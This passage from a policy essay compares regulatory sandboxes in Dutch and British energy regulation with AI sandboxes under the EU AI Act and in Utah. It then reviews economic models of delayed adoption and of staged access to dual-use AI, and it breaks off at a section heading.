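Energy tax was a large part of the problem. In 2019 it made up almost 10 of the roughly 20 cents a household paid for a kilowatt-hour. Some groups had assumed they would owe no tax on electricity they generated and used among themselves. The tax authority disagreed, and a few groups received large bills for unpaid tax. Two project grids were still fighting the tax authority in court when RVO reviewed the scheme in 2024. A group with a battery could owe the tax twice, once for charging the battery and once for using the stored electricity, although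 new European rules were due to end this.

Network charges weakened the large experiments in particular. The regional operator charged each household a fixed amount based on the capacity of its connection, however evenly it used electricity. Residents who ran their washing machines when the sun was shining might save the operator the cost of a thicker cable, but their own network bills would not fall. Operators could apply for a separate exemption from the tariff rules, and at least one did, but the residents' scheme did not include that exemption.

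The groups also lacked money and expertise. The scheme came with no funding, and volunteers had to master network, tax and privacy law. RVO had not prepared the network operators, ACM or the tax authority for the new decree, so residents sometimes had to explain the rules to them. Residents who persuaded one department of a network operator might have to start again with its executives. Some operators thought even 10,000 households were too few to justify paying for help balancing the network.

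The four early projects are a small sample, and all had won approval. But van der Heijden and colleagues, who interviewed three groups that had withdrawn as well, also found that exemption holders had trouble making their projects pay. Groups had almost no way to save money except by avoiding connection charges or building a network more cheaply, so an exemption was worthwhile mainly for new housing. One project built its own network for less and passed the savings on to residents.

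### Six years without an answer

The Dutch government wanted the trials to show whether the Electricity Act had to apply in full to local renewable power. In April 2021, van der Heijden and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet tell. The projects were too few and too small. Nobody had measured how heavily the homes used the network before the trials, often because the homes had not been built yet. The groups had to file progress reports, but many were incomplete and hard to compare.

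The evaluation found that people in the projects had learned a lot about managing demand. The projects that were running seemed to ease local congestion slightly, mostly with existing technology, and network operators got to know customers they could not easily have reached on their own. But the projects had produced no striking breakthroughs or large savings, and the evidence could not show whether the country should relax its rules.

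By then the programme had closed. RVO had stopped taking applications in 2018, and the ministry had drafted a successor that would have allowed larger projects and experiments with gas. Van der Waal and colleagues criticised the ministry for drafting it before evaluating the first scheme and for not consulting existing participants.

The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, objected to the successor decree for other reasons. It questioned whether a decree of this kind was the right instrument and whether it was compatible with European law. The Council gave this advice in February 2020, and the minister responded in December 2020, abandoning the decree (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, draft text of *Besluit experimenten Elektriciteitswet 1998 en Gaswet*). The ministry later added that a new Energy Act would give energy communities more freedom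 anyway, so it saw no reason for another round of similar trials.

The government therefore closed the programme for legal reasons and because it expected new legislation to take over, not because the trials had failed or had answered the question.

### Did the new Dutch law use the results?

The dates make it unlikely that the official evaluation shaped the first draft of the Energy Act.

| Date | Event |
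|---|---|
| July 2012 | Dutch law first permits experiments with electricity rules |
| April 2015 | The decree on local trials takes effect |
| 2018 | Applications close |
| June 2019 | The European Union adopts new rules on energy communities |
| December 2020 | The ministry publishes a draft Energy Act |
| April 2021 | The official evaluation of the trials appears |
| January 2025 | RVO completes its second review |
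| January 2026 | The Energy Act takes effect |

The ministry published its draft four months before the evaluation was ready. Officials may have learned something earlier from RVO, which supervised the projects, but European law better explains the new freedoms. The draft was the Dutch response to a 2019 directive that gave energy communities a place in the electricity market.

The two main exemptions had different outcomes. The 2020 draft still required energy communities to hold a licence for most kinds of supply. By 2025, RVO was saying that the large experiments could practise licence-free sharing within a community before the new Act took effect. The law had moved towards what the trials allowed, but the trials could hardly have caused the change in their early years, since no large experiment was running in 2021.

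Four of the large experiments have since joined a project called Local4Local, which is developing a system for members to sell each other electricity at close to cost price. Their work could help other communities use the new law. However, RVO found that people disagreed about whether "energy sharing" meant selling electricity to one another or jointly limiting how much network capacity they needed. The groups also had no project manager and estimated that they needed €700,000 to €800,000 to continue.

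The exemption that let residents run their own network did not become a general right. European law allows a country to give energy communities this right, but the Dutch draft did not, and RVO found that the bill it reviewed did not either. RVO concluded that the large experiments could probably continue under the new Act without major changes, but that the project grids could not once their exemptions ran out.

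There is a good argument for refusing the right. Several people told van der Heijden and colleagues that they would rather not be responsible for preventing voltage drops and keeping a network reliable. But the ministry had left the right out of its draft before the evaluators reported these doubts, so it did not learn from this evidence what not to permit.

Almost eleven years passed between the decree and the new Act, and neither evaluation identifies a permanent rule that the ministry adopted because of a trial. The projects took years to start, the groups kept poor records, and the ministry had to follow the European timetable for new legislation whether or not the trials had finished.

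### Advice and short trials in Great Britain

Ofgem, which regulates gas and electricity in Great Britain, launched its Innovation Link in December 2016. The service combined an innovation hub, like the one at the FCA, with a sandbox. Ofgem worked out exemptions case by case. Start-ups, established energy companies and public bodies could all apply.

The consultancy CEPA evaluated the service for Ofgem. It counted about 490 enquiries to the advice service, with these results:

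| Result | Enquiries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion tailored to the proposal | 154 | 31% |
| Basic information | 138 | 28% |
| Referral | 64 | 13% |
| Enquirer withdrew | 110 | 22% |
| Ineligible | 24 | 5% |

About 60% of enquiries therefore ended with information or an opinion. According to CEPA's *Evaluation of the Innovation Link* (2021), one innovator sought exemptions and discovered that its business did not need any. In the Netherlands, some groups redesigned their projects after talking to network operators and then needed their exemption very little or not at all.

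In the sandbox's first two application rounds, both in 2017, Ofgem approved seven trials, and three went ahead. They tested local generation, storage and more flexible ways of using energy. One participant got an exemption from billing rules so that it could give customers a clearer bill. Without the exemption, it could not have told whether customers disliked the service or just the more confusing bill the rules required.

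Running the sandbox may have slowed the advice service. Ofgem's average response time rose from 18 days in 2016 to 47 in 2017, which CEPA attributes to a surge in demand from the two application rounds. By 2021 the average had fallen to nine days.

Innovators told CEPA that the advice service gave them confidence and helped them reach the market sooner, but this evidence is weak. CEPA sent a survey to 200 users and received 18 replies. It also interviewed three organisations that had used the service several times and two that had run trials. CEPA acknowledged that satisfied users were probably overrepresented. Only six of 14 respondents said the service had improved results for their customers.

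In its response, Ofgem (2021) emphasised CEPA's conclusion that the service had met its original objectives and that innovators still needed it. The interviews and survey support this conclusion for advice to firms. They cannot show whether households benefited, and CEPA says it could not attribute to the service any specific benefit or harm to customers.

### What Ofgem changed

CEPA did not measure how the trials affected Ofgem's rules. It had no time to survey Ofgem's other teams on whether they had used the sandbox's findings. It did learn that Innovation Link staff took part in working groups on the industry codes, the detailed technical and commercial rules of the energy market.

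Most of the changes that CEPA does record made it easier to hold further trials. In August 2018, the company that administers the code for balancing supply and demand approved its own sandbox procedure. A month later, Ofgem approved a principle that requires all code administrators to support innovators. Ofgem published what it had learned from running the sandbox in October 2018, and relaunched the scheme in July 2020, adding exemptions from important industry codes.

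This is the clearest case of a British trial leading to a lasting change. The relaunch came almost three and a half years after the first application round, and Ofgem did not approve a project under the new arrangements until February 2021. Ofgem had learned how to run a better sandbox, which benefited future participants, but households outside the trials still bought electricity under the same rules.

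Ofgem also published guides on how to sell electricity. It wrote one because innovators kept asking about the subject, and another after it noticed growing interest in electric vehicles. Like some of the FCA's guidance, these guides came from enquiries and did not need a live trial.

The larger reforms have been harder. British households normally buy all their electricity from a single licensed supplier, an arrangement the industry calls the supplier hub. In 2021 CEPA recommended that Ofgem set up formal channels for using lessons from innovators in major reforms, including any change to the supplier hub. It quoted a report for the European Commission warning that bringing new business models into British regulation would take "explicit plans and commitment".

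Five years later, *Stuck in the Sandbox*, published in July 2026 by the consumer charity Citizens Advice, described a decade in which Ofgem and the government considered reforms to the retail market but changed little. It also reported that work on new supply models had stalled. The energy price crisis that began in 2021 may explain part of the delay. Still, more than nine years after the first application round, the available evaluations do not trace any permanent supply rule to a sandbox trial.

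### Eight countries compared

Other European countries have set up energy sandboxes even though the Dutch closed theirs. This contradiction led Beckstedde, Correa Ramírez and colleagues (2023) to ask in *Energy Policy* whether sandboxes speed up energy innovation. They examined Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. For each country, they looked at what the approved projects covered, which rules the regulator had waived, and how the legal framework affected the scheme's potential to bring innovation.

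The projects differ widely between the two countries. Dutch residents took over the jobs of supplier and network operator. In Britain, *Regulatory Sandbox: UK Power Networks* reports that Ofgem granted a sandbox in June 2021 to two regional network companies that wanted to test a new method of price discovery. A rule that prevents neighbours from selling electricity to each other has little in common with a rule about how a network company sets its prices, so the number of approved projects is a poor measure of how much each country learned.

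Beckstedde and colleagues use the comparison to identify areas of innovation and regulatory learning, and to recommend good practice for designing a scheme. The comparison is useful to a regulator that has already decided to have a sandbox. It cannot establish how much the sandboxes sped up innovation, because approved projects alone do not show what would have happened without approval.

Better evidence would need a comparison like the one Cornelli and colleagues made in finance, between firms already in a sandbox and firms that entered later. Three completed British trials and ten operating Dutch projects would be too few for that method. RVO acknowledges that the Dutch "experiments" had no control group and were really pilots or sandboxes.

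### Who influenced the regulators

Some of the signs that raised suspicion of capture in Canada and Brazil also appear in the Netherlands. The exemptions were very long, and RVO advised groups on their projects before deciding whether to approve them. ACM examined six groups' methods for calculating network charges and accepted all six.

But the residents' groups had very little power over the rules. They got no relief from energy tax, and the ministry did not consult them on the successor decree. Van der Waal and colleagues contrast their treatment with the special tax rulings that large international companies had received. RVO also published a frank account of the scheme's problems, which a captured agency would be unlikely to do. The length of the exemptions is less suspicious than in Canada, because the government set it in advance rather than repeatedly renewing short exemptions.

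Established network operators had more influence than residents over the Dutch scheme. RVO asked operators to comment on proposed project grids, and in practice a group needed its operator's support to get an exemption. The operators had legitimate concerns, since they might have to take over a badly built grid after ten years and pay to repair it. They also had an interest in keeping networks in their own hands, and this is more likely to have shaped the scheme than the residents' private interests.

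Admitting only citizens' groups also did not guarantee that residents were in charge. At Collegepark Zwijsen, a former school converted into 115 flats, the developer designed the project and applied for the exemption on behalf of an owners' association that did not exist yet. Endona, a cooperative, limited membership to its board so that it could make decisions efficiently.

The decree relied partly on members to protect their own interests by controlling their association. ACM found that some participants had a legal right to switch suppliers but no real way to do so, and that projects were not open enough about what it would cost to leave. Residents can therefore need as much protection from a small cooperative as from a large utility.

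The British scheme was more like the schemes in finance. About half the enquiries came from inside the energy sector, and CEPA warned that informal access might favour firms that already knew people at Ofgem. Some innovators found that investors and other partners trusted them more after hearing they were in contact with Ofgem, although Ofgem did not intend its advice as an endorsement. There is no evidence that Ofgem relaxed its rules improperly for anyone, but CEPA did not look for regulatory capture, and most of the people it spoke to had used the service.

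Ofgem requires sandbox applicants to share what they learn. Competitors and the public can then benefit from a trial that only one company was allowed to run, if Ofgem or the company publishes enough detail for others to use.

### What long and short trials taught

The long Dutch trials revealed problems that a two-year trial would probably have missed. By 2024, several groups were struggling to find new board members, and many boards depended on people who had retired from the energy industry. One project's smart meters sent their data over an old mobile network that phone companies were shutting down, and its volunteers lacked the time and expertise to replace the system easily.

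Another group found that the municipality had connected public charging points to the group's private grid, so the project was paying for the electricity. The group had not realised that it needed to register its cables on official maps. The municipality corrected the mistake and told the group to register the cables.

At Republica, an apartment project in Amsterdam, the developer was spending almost all his working time on tasks that an energy supplier would normally do. Republica and another project, Zeuven Heuvels, wanted to stop, but RVO did not yet know how they could hand their grids over to the network operator. ACM had already warned by 2021 that projects had not made enough arrangements for ending. The same question will arise for the other project grids when their exemptions expire.

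The British trials were better suited to learning how customers react. A participant could find out within months whether people understood a new bill, and could change it before offering the service more widely. Two years is too short to learn whether volunteers will still be willing to run a network in year eight, or whether a battery will pay for itself. It also leaves little time to recover the cost of cables and equipment, which may discourage groups from building anything substantial.

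The Dutch case shows that even a long trial can produce little usable evidence if nobody plans the measurements at the start. RVO could have compared each project grid with a similar new estate on ordinary connections, since new housing has no earlier electricity use as a baseline. Ten years of meter readings from both would have shown whether residents who ran their own grid put less strain on the public network.

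## Regulatory sandboxes for AI

The European Union's AI Act took effect in August 2024. It obliges every member state to run a regulatory sandbox for AI or share one with other countries, so governments cannot simply drop the policy as the Dutch government could drop its energy sandbox. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) explains the hope that regulators who watch AI systems in operation can see where the risks arise and adjust their requirements to match.

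### What an AI sandbox can relax

A sandbox's powers depend on who runs it. A data protection authority can explain how privacy law applies to a product but cannot suspend it, so its "sandbox" is closer to an innovation hub, though with longer and more detailed advice. An American state can also waive some of its own rules.

The EU scheme relaxes the rules very little. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, as amended (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*), a developer agrees on a plan with a national authority, then trains or tests its system under supervision for a limited time. If the developer keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities may not fine it for breaching the Act. The same protection covers other laws, such as privacy law, if the regulator responsible took an active part and gave guidance. The developer still has to pay for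 any harm it causes to third parties.

The one real exception to the rules is for personal data. Article 59, in the marked-up text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), lets developers reuse data lawfully collected for another purpose if the new system serves a substantial public interest, such as detecting disease. A developer could train a cancer-detection system on scans a hospital made to treat its patients. It would have to show that anonymous or synthetic data would not work, keep the scans in an isolated environment, and delete them afterwards. It could not use the results to make decisions about those patients.

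The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo doubts that this is as useful as it looks. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she points out that the EU's privacy law has its own test for reusing data, and that it is far from clear how the two fit together. She also thinks developers get too little for volunteering for supervision, since they receive guidance and protection from fines but no tax relief or protection from liability.

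Developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, can also test them on real people without joining a sandbox. They need an approved plan and the consent of the people involved, and they must be able to reverse the system's decisions. In many cases, the plan counts as approved if the authority has not replied within 30 days. The test can last six months and be extended once for up to six more. A company that wants to move quickly may well prefer this to a sandbox, and the regulator would learn less as a result.

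### Who gets to read the exit report

During a trial, the authority must look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and check that the developer's remedies work. It can suspend the test temporarily or permanently, and must then inform the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act. But it must also use its discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI". Allen blames this double role of supervisor and sponsor for regulatory capture in finance.

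At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the developer did, what happened and what they learned. High-risk systems have to pass a conformity assessment before sale, and the assessors must take the exit report "positively into account", but the report alone is not enough to pass. According to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*, the draft rules treat the report only as evidence of participation and learning.

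The duties to share results are weak for a scheme meant to help regulators learn. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, may read an exit report only if the developer agrees, and the public may read it only if the supervising authority agrees too. A developer whose test went badly can therefore keep the report from everyone except that authority. Ofgem, by contrast, requires participants in its energy sandbox to share what they learn.

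Authorities must publish annual reports, or at least abstracts of them, covering incidents, lessons and any changes they recommend to the Act. They could use these to share the general lessons of a failed test without naming the company. The first report is not due until a year after a sandbox opens, so a country that opens one in August 2027 will not have to report until August 2028.

### A year's postponement

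Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to get a sandbox running. On 16 June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to move the deadline to 2 August 2027 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the law changed on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

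Few countries would have met the original deadline. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the Parliament, cites Deirdre Ahern's August 2025 count, in which only Spain had a sandbox running, five countries were building one, four had said they intended to, and 16 had announced no plans. Nine months later, when negotiators agreed on the postponement, The Regulatory Review still counted only one running. Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) also describes Denmark's sandbox as operational, which would make two, but that sandbox began with data protection and was to add the AI Act later.

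The Commission was also late in adopting common rules for the sandboxes. The rules were still in draft when the EU's data protection supervisor commented on them in March 2026 (EDPS, 2026), so national authorities had to design their schemes and train staff without knowing the final requirements. In the meantime, Germany's Bundesnetzagentur ran a simulated sandbox, and an EU-funded project held practice trials from October 2025 to April 2026 (EUSAiR, *AI Regulatory Sandboxes*).

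| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act, including sandboxes |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Original deadline for national sandboxes |
| 2 August 2027 | New deadline |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply |

The new dates leave little time for trials. An authority has up to three months to decide on an application, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a company that applies that day may have only one month to test a stand-alone system before the rules apply to it. The original timetable left even less time, because the sandboxes and those rules were due on the same day.

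Raposo writes that by postponing the deadline, Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". The technical standards that companies need to comply are unfinished, and few organisations are qualified to assess high-risk systems. A later deadline does not by itself fix either problem. Her objection applies equally to delaying the release of an AI model, because the extra months help only if someone does the necessary work during them.

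### Spain's twelve systems

Spain set up its sandbox by decree in 2023 and opened it in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. In December 2025 the Spanish authority, AESIA, published guidelines on complying with the AI Act. According to Marcelin, experience from the sandbox made the guidelines possible.

This was fast compared with other sandboxes. The FCA took more than two years to get from its first fintech trials to draft guidance on cryptoassets, while AESIA published its guidelines within a year of opening. The benefit also reached beyond the 12 participants, since any company preparing for the Act can read the guidelines.

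But the guidelines did not change any rules. AESIA was explaining a law that the EU had already passed, and it would have needed to publish guidance even without a sandbox. The trials may have made the guidelines more practical, but Marcelin does not identify a passage that AESIA wrote differently because of what it saw in one of the systems. The note also does not report how the 12 systems performed.

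### Advice in Norway and Britain

Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, has run an AI sandbox since 2021. It takes on a few projects at a time, works with each for some months on how privacy law applies, and publishes an exit report that other organisations can use. The sandbox does not exempt projects from any rules.

NAV, the Norwegian welfare agency, was an early participant. It wanted to predict how long people on sick leave would be away from work, so that case workers could decide whom to call to a follow-up meeting. Datatilsynet thought NAV could probably use such a tool, but doubted that the law allowed NAV to train it on the files of people who had been ill in the past. Discovering this legal uncertainty was useful, but the sandbox could not resolve it, because only the legislature or the government could supply a clearer legal basis.

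In 2024 Datatilsynet and the Norwegian university NTNU examined Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built on a general-purpose model. A main lesson was that Copilot can find anything its user has permission to open, so employers with careless file permissions have to fix them before adopting it. This practical advice applies to thousands of workplaces, and following it means changing a habit, which is the kind of societal adaptation that a delay is supposed to allow. However, Copilot was already on sale, so the trial did not delay its release.

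Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, began the AI Airlock, a similar scheme for medical devices, in 2024. Its first round ended in spring 2025. Participants included a tool that uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions from official treatment guidelines. The regulator wanted to know how to detect invented answers, how much a device should explain to the clinician, and how to monitor a device after it goes on sale. A second round with seven products followed. Taking part did not count as approval, and the rules for medical devices still applied.

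The MHRA linked the Airlock to a national commission that it set up in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in health care. Like the FCA's stablecoin trials, the Airlock could therefore inform rules that officials had not yet written. Its findings are more likely to influence regulation than those of the Dutch energy projects, which arrived after the ministry had drafted its law.

### Waivers in Utah

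Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which opened in 2024, signs agreements with individual companies to reduce penalties or relax state rules for up to a year, with a possible extension. The European authorities mostly cannot do this.

Utah made its first agreement in late 2024 with ElizaChat, a company developing a mental-health chatbot for teenagers. In March 2025 the state passed a law that requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and bans companies from selling the health information users give them. Of all the AI sandboxes, Utah's has come closest to producing a new binding rule.

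The law passed only a few months after the agreement, so the trial itself could have contributed little to it. The law more likely came from the office's work studying AI in mental health and consulting people in the field. A research office with no power to waive rules could have done the same work.

A bolder trial began in January 2026, when Utah allowed Doctronic's AI system to renew routine prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case. Doctors first had to review 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Officials need a live test to learn how often such a system makes dangerous mistakes, but the test puts patients at risk. The most informative results would be the error rate in the reviewed cases and a comparison with renewals by doctors.

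### Products rather than frontier models

These schemes test products, such as a prescription service, a medical reference tool and an office assistant. None has reported testing a frontier general-purpose model before its release. Where a product uses a general-purpose model, the model is usually on the market already. Government testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute examine frontier models, but outside any sandbox.

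The EU AI Act makes this likely to continue, because its sandboxes are for AI "systems", which it treats separately from the general-purpose models inside them. One possible exception is a new EU-level sandbox that the AI Office may set up for systems it supervises. These include systems whose developer also made the underlying model, so a frontier company could in principle enter a new chatbot. The law firm CMS reported in January 2026 that, under the proposal, the AI Office would run the sandbox from 2028. Taking part would be voluntary, and because the sandbox is for systems not yet on the market, a developer would have to hold back its product while rivals released theirs.

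The exit reports are also a poor source of information about risks to society. Authorities have to consider health, safety and fundamental rights, but only for one system under one plan. A trial of a writing assistant for scientists would show whether it invents references or mishandles personal data, but not that submissions to arXiv would double once everybody had such a tool, because that problem comes from the number of users.

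Other parts of the AI Act are better suited to problems of that kind. *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn under the Act, lists serious-incident reports, monitoring after sale and market surveillance alongside the sandboxes. All three cover products in ordinary use, but they produce information only after release, too late to warn anyone about the system that caused an incident.

### A trial of nine months

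The AI Act requires only that the length of a trial suit the complexity and scale of the project, and the authority can extend it. Six months is a reasonable guess, since FCA tests last about that long, as did the EU's practice trials. With three months for the decision, a full cycle would take at least nine months, not counting the time to agree on a plan and write the exit report.

Suppose a company had applied to a sandbox in February 2026 with a recruitment tool built on Claude Opus 4.6, released that month. It would have finished in November. In the meantime, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and released Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 at the start of September. The company could sell its tool with the old model, and the sandbox findings would still hold. If it switched to a newer model, it would have to measure again how often the tool made mistakes or treated applicants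 unfairly.

Some sandbox findings stay valid longer than others. NAV needed to know whether it could lawfully train on old case files, and the answer is the same for any algorithm. Advice to tidy up file permissions also applies after the model changes, but a measured error rate may not. Sandboxes can therefore keep up with AI on questions about law and organisation, but a nine-month cycle is too slow for questions about what a model can do.

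### Ringe's case and Allen's

Wolf-Georg Ringe, a law professor whose 2023 argument Allen quotes at length, claims four benefits for AI sandboxes. They help companies bring products to market sooner. They let regulators find dangers in a controlled setting, before consumers are exposed to them. They bring regulators and companies together, which leads to better rules. And they allow a quick response, whereas legislation is slow. His example of slow legislation is the AI Act, which the Commission proposed before ChatGPT existed.

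Europe's experience counts against the last claim. The sandboxes were part of the same proposal, and the last of them may open more than six years after it. A sandbox may be flexible once it exists, but a government must first pass a law, find staff and agree on procedures. A single state can move much faster, as Utah did. The evidence on market access comes from fintech, where the British sandbox probably helped firms raise money. The AI schemes have published no comparable evidence.

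Ringe's claim about collaboration has better support. Regulators in Spain and Norway worked closely with developers and published advice that outsiders can use. The Airlock and the Utah prescription trial address the right sort of question about safety, but they don't yet show that a sandbox prevented harm.

Allen opposes AI sandboxes mainly because she thinks they remove legal protections to help an industry that needs no help. She cites the scholars Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy, who argue that loosening rules makes most sense in fields with little innovation. AI is hardly such a field, since venture capitalists put $3.9 billion into generative AI start-ups in the third quarter of 2024, not counting $6.6 billion for OpenAI. She wants regulators to make new technology meet existing standards, even if this slows it down, and to learn about it through ordinary contact with companies.

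Part of her case is out of date. In early 2025 she doubted that generative AI would prove useful enough to justify special treatment, because it invented facts and people had found few business uses for it. Anthropic's models have since found thousands of serious software flaws and helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. But her legal argument matters more as AI becomes more capable, because waiving a rule for a more powerful system is riskier.

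Her objection to waivers also applies much more to Utah than to the EU, whose scheme leaves nearly all the rules in place, though that may change. *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 4 December 2026) reported that EU governments had agreed on non-binding common principles for sandboxes in every field, under which companies can get temporary exemptions from specific requirements. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal behind these principles as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Divissenko welcomes that simplification, but it is close to what Allen fears.

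Judging by the results so far, Allen is right that most of the benefit of sandboxes comes from advice. The clearest products of these schemes are the Norwegian reports and the Spanish guidelines, and neither required a regulator to lift a rule. Utah's chatbot law probably didn't either. Allen was too pessimistic about whether regulators would learn anything worth sharing, although they might have learned as much for less money from the innovation hub she proposed.

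Cost will matter more as the EU's deadline approaches. Allen cites a survey in which almost two thirds of the financial regulators interviewed had seriously underestimated the resources their sandboxes would need. Small jurisdictions may also attract few applicants. In early 2025, Arizona's fintech sandbox had one participant, and 13 others had taken part in the previous five years. Marcelin adds that if some authorities have fewer resources than others, developers may choose the least demanding sandbox. The Act encourages this by giving participation in any national sandbox the same legal effect throughout the EU.

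## How economic models set the length of a delay

In most of these cases, rivals, regulators' habits and legislative timetables determined how long the delay lasted. Economists have tried to work out the best length. Their models show what would make a longer delay worthwhile, but economists can't use them to set a date because nobody knows the right numbers to put in.

### A disaster that may never come

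Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology makes output grow faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. A sector that has switched may then be unable to go back. For example, schools might not be able to stop using chatbots even after learning that the chatbots harm pupils.

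Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one is mildly good news. Let p₀ be the chance of a disaster at the start, and let λ be 1 divided by the average number of years a disaster would take to arrive. After t quiet years, the remaining chance is:

p(t) = p₀e^(−λt) / (p₀e^(−λt) + 1 − p₀)

Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which the chance starts at 20% and the average arrival time is 20 years, so λ is 0.05. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40.

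A sector should switch when:

gain this year > p × λ × η × loss from getting stuck

Here η is the probability that a sector cannot switch back, and the loss covers all future years. The best path is gradual because, as p falls and the technology improves, the sectors where misuse would do the least damage pass this test first and the most dangerous ones pass it last.

In the example, half the sectors could not switch back, and a disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. The model's formula then gives these shares of sectors that should have switched:

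| Years from the start | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The faster technology should start spreading slightly earlier, because it soon outperforms the old one. By year 30, though, it should be less widespread than the slower one, because damage grows along with the technology. A better language model, for example, can write better disinformation. To add up a permanent loss, economists divide the first year's amount by the discount rate (4% in the example) minus the growth rate. A loss that starts at 1 a year counts as about 71 if it grows by 2.6% a year, and as 500 if it grows by 3.8%. The future benefits grow too, but a short delay gives up only a small part of them, while a sector that gets stuck bears the loss permanently.

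This result holds only if the damage is large and grows with capability. If the technology would be worth more than the damage even after a disaster, faster growth is a reason to switch sooner. The same is true if the damage is a fixed amount, as Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) showed in an earlier version of the paper. They think damage that grows with capability fits AI better. That seems right for cyberattacks, but less so for cheating on homework, which mediocre chatbots already made easy.

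Unregulated firms switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order, since disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, but it is closer to staged deployment by permitted use, because no regulator supervises a trial.

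### Harms that appear only in use

In that model, p falls at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption partly for simplicity, and argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. The economist Joshua Gans shows how much the results depend on this assumption. In his model, from *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), people discover harm by using AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first of two periods equals the share of possible use that society allows. If society allows no use, people are as uncertain at the start of the second period as they were at the start of the first.

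Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and has a 40% chance of also doing damage of 3. Using it fully for one period loses 0.2 on average (1 − 0.4 × 3) but reveals whether it is harmful. There is a 60% chance that it is safe, in which case society gets another benefit of 1 in the second period, worth perhaps 0.9 today. The total is −0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.34, so society should start at once. If laboratory tests were equally good at revealing whether AI is harmful, waiting would be better, because society could get the 0.54 without the initial loss of 0.2.

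These figures assume that society can stop using AI if it proves harmful. If it can't, they are a reason against any early use. In general, someone optimistic enough to adopt AI without more evidence should adopt it more slowly if the decision is irreversible. A mild pessimist may still want a little early use to learn from it.

Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond to a technology. The flood of papers at arXiv was one such harm. By contrast, Anthropic could measure the hacking ability of Mythos Preview before releasing it. A single waiting period for a whole model is therefore crude, and it may be better to hold back the uses that a laboratory can test and release the rest. Anthropic did roughly this with Claude Fable 5, which blocked most security work. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) similarly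 argues for running small experiments while people can still limit the damage, instead of pausing.

### A bank's race against an attacker

Both models are about how people find out whether a technology is dangerous. The defenders who got Mythos Preview early already knew it was dangerous and needed time to repair their software. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models a similar situation, in which a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs what it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to break in. If the bank gets the AI tool first, it can remove some flaws before any attack begins.

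The speed of repair matters at least as much as the length of the head start. If the bank removes a share r of the remaining flaws each month, then after T months it has removed 1 − (1 − r)^T of them. At 10% a month, it removes 34% of the flaws in four months. At 20% a month, it removes 59% in the same time, which would take about eight and a half months at 10%. Doubling the repair rate therefore removes slightly more flaws than doubling the time does. Open-source maintainers, whose backlog tripled in 2026, did not reach even the 10% rate.

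The initial number of flaws also matters. Suppose the attacker has a 5% chance of finding any given flaw. If the software has ten flaws, the chance of a break-in is 40%, and removing six of them cuts it to 19%. If it has 100, the chance is over 99%, and removing 59 cuts it only to 88%. Gans's policy results apply to a bank whose initial exposure is small, so they may not carry over to software with thousands of flaws.

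A bank that is liable for the full cost of a break-in will spend more on repairs during its head start than one that is liable for only part. If the bank repairs 10% of its remaining flaws each month, half are left after six and a half months. At 20% a month, half are left after about three. An attacker who expects quick repairs therefore searches harder as soon as the tool is available. Gans finds that the bank's extra spending can exceed the harm it prevents, so it can be better to make the bank pay for only part of the damage. The attacker cannot speed up its search while only the bank has the tool, so a longer head start justifies stronger liability, and a long enough one justifies full liability.

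In this model, the best choice can be to release the tool immediately, stage access or withhold it. Immediate release makes sense when the public would lose a lot by waiting and a head start would prevent little harm. Staging makes sense when the bank can repair a great deal in a short time. Withholding is best if, even after the bank has prepared, the expected harm exceeds the value of general access. If AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, staging becomes the best choice in more situations, but the best head start does not necessarily get longer.

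The bank resembles the large firms that Mosk studied, which can repair their own products. It is a poor model of volunteer maintainers, because making them legally liable for break-ins would not give them more time.

### Amodei's 60 to 90 days

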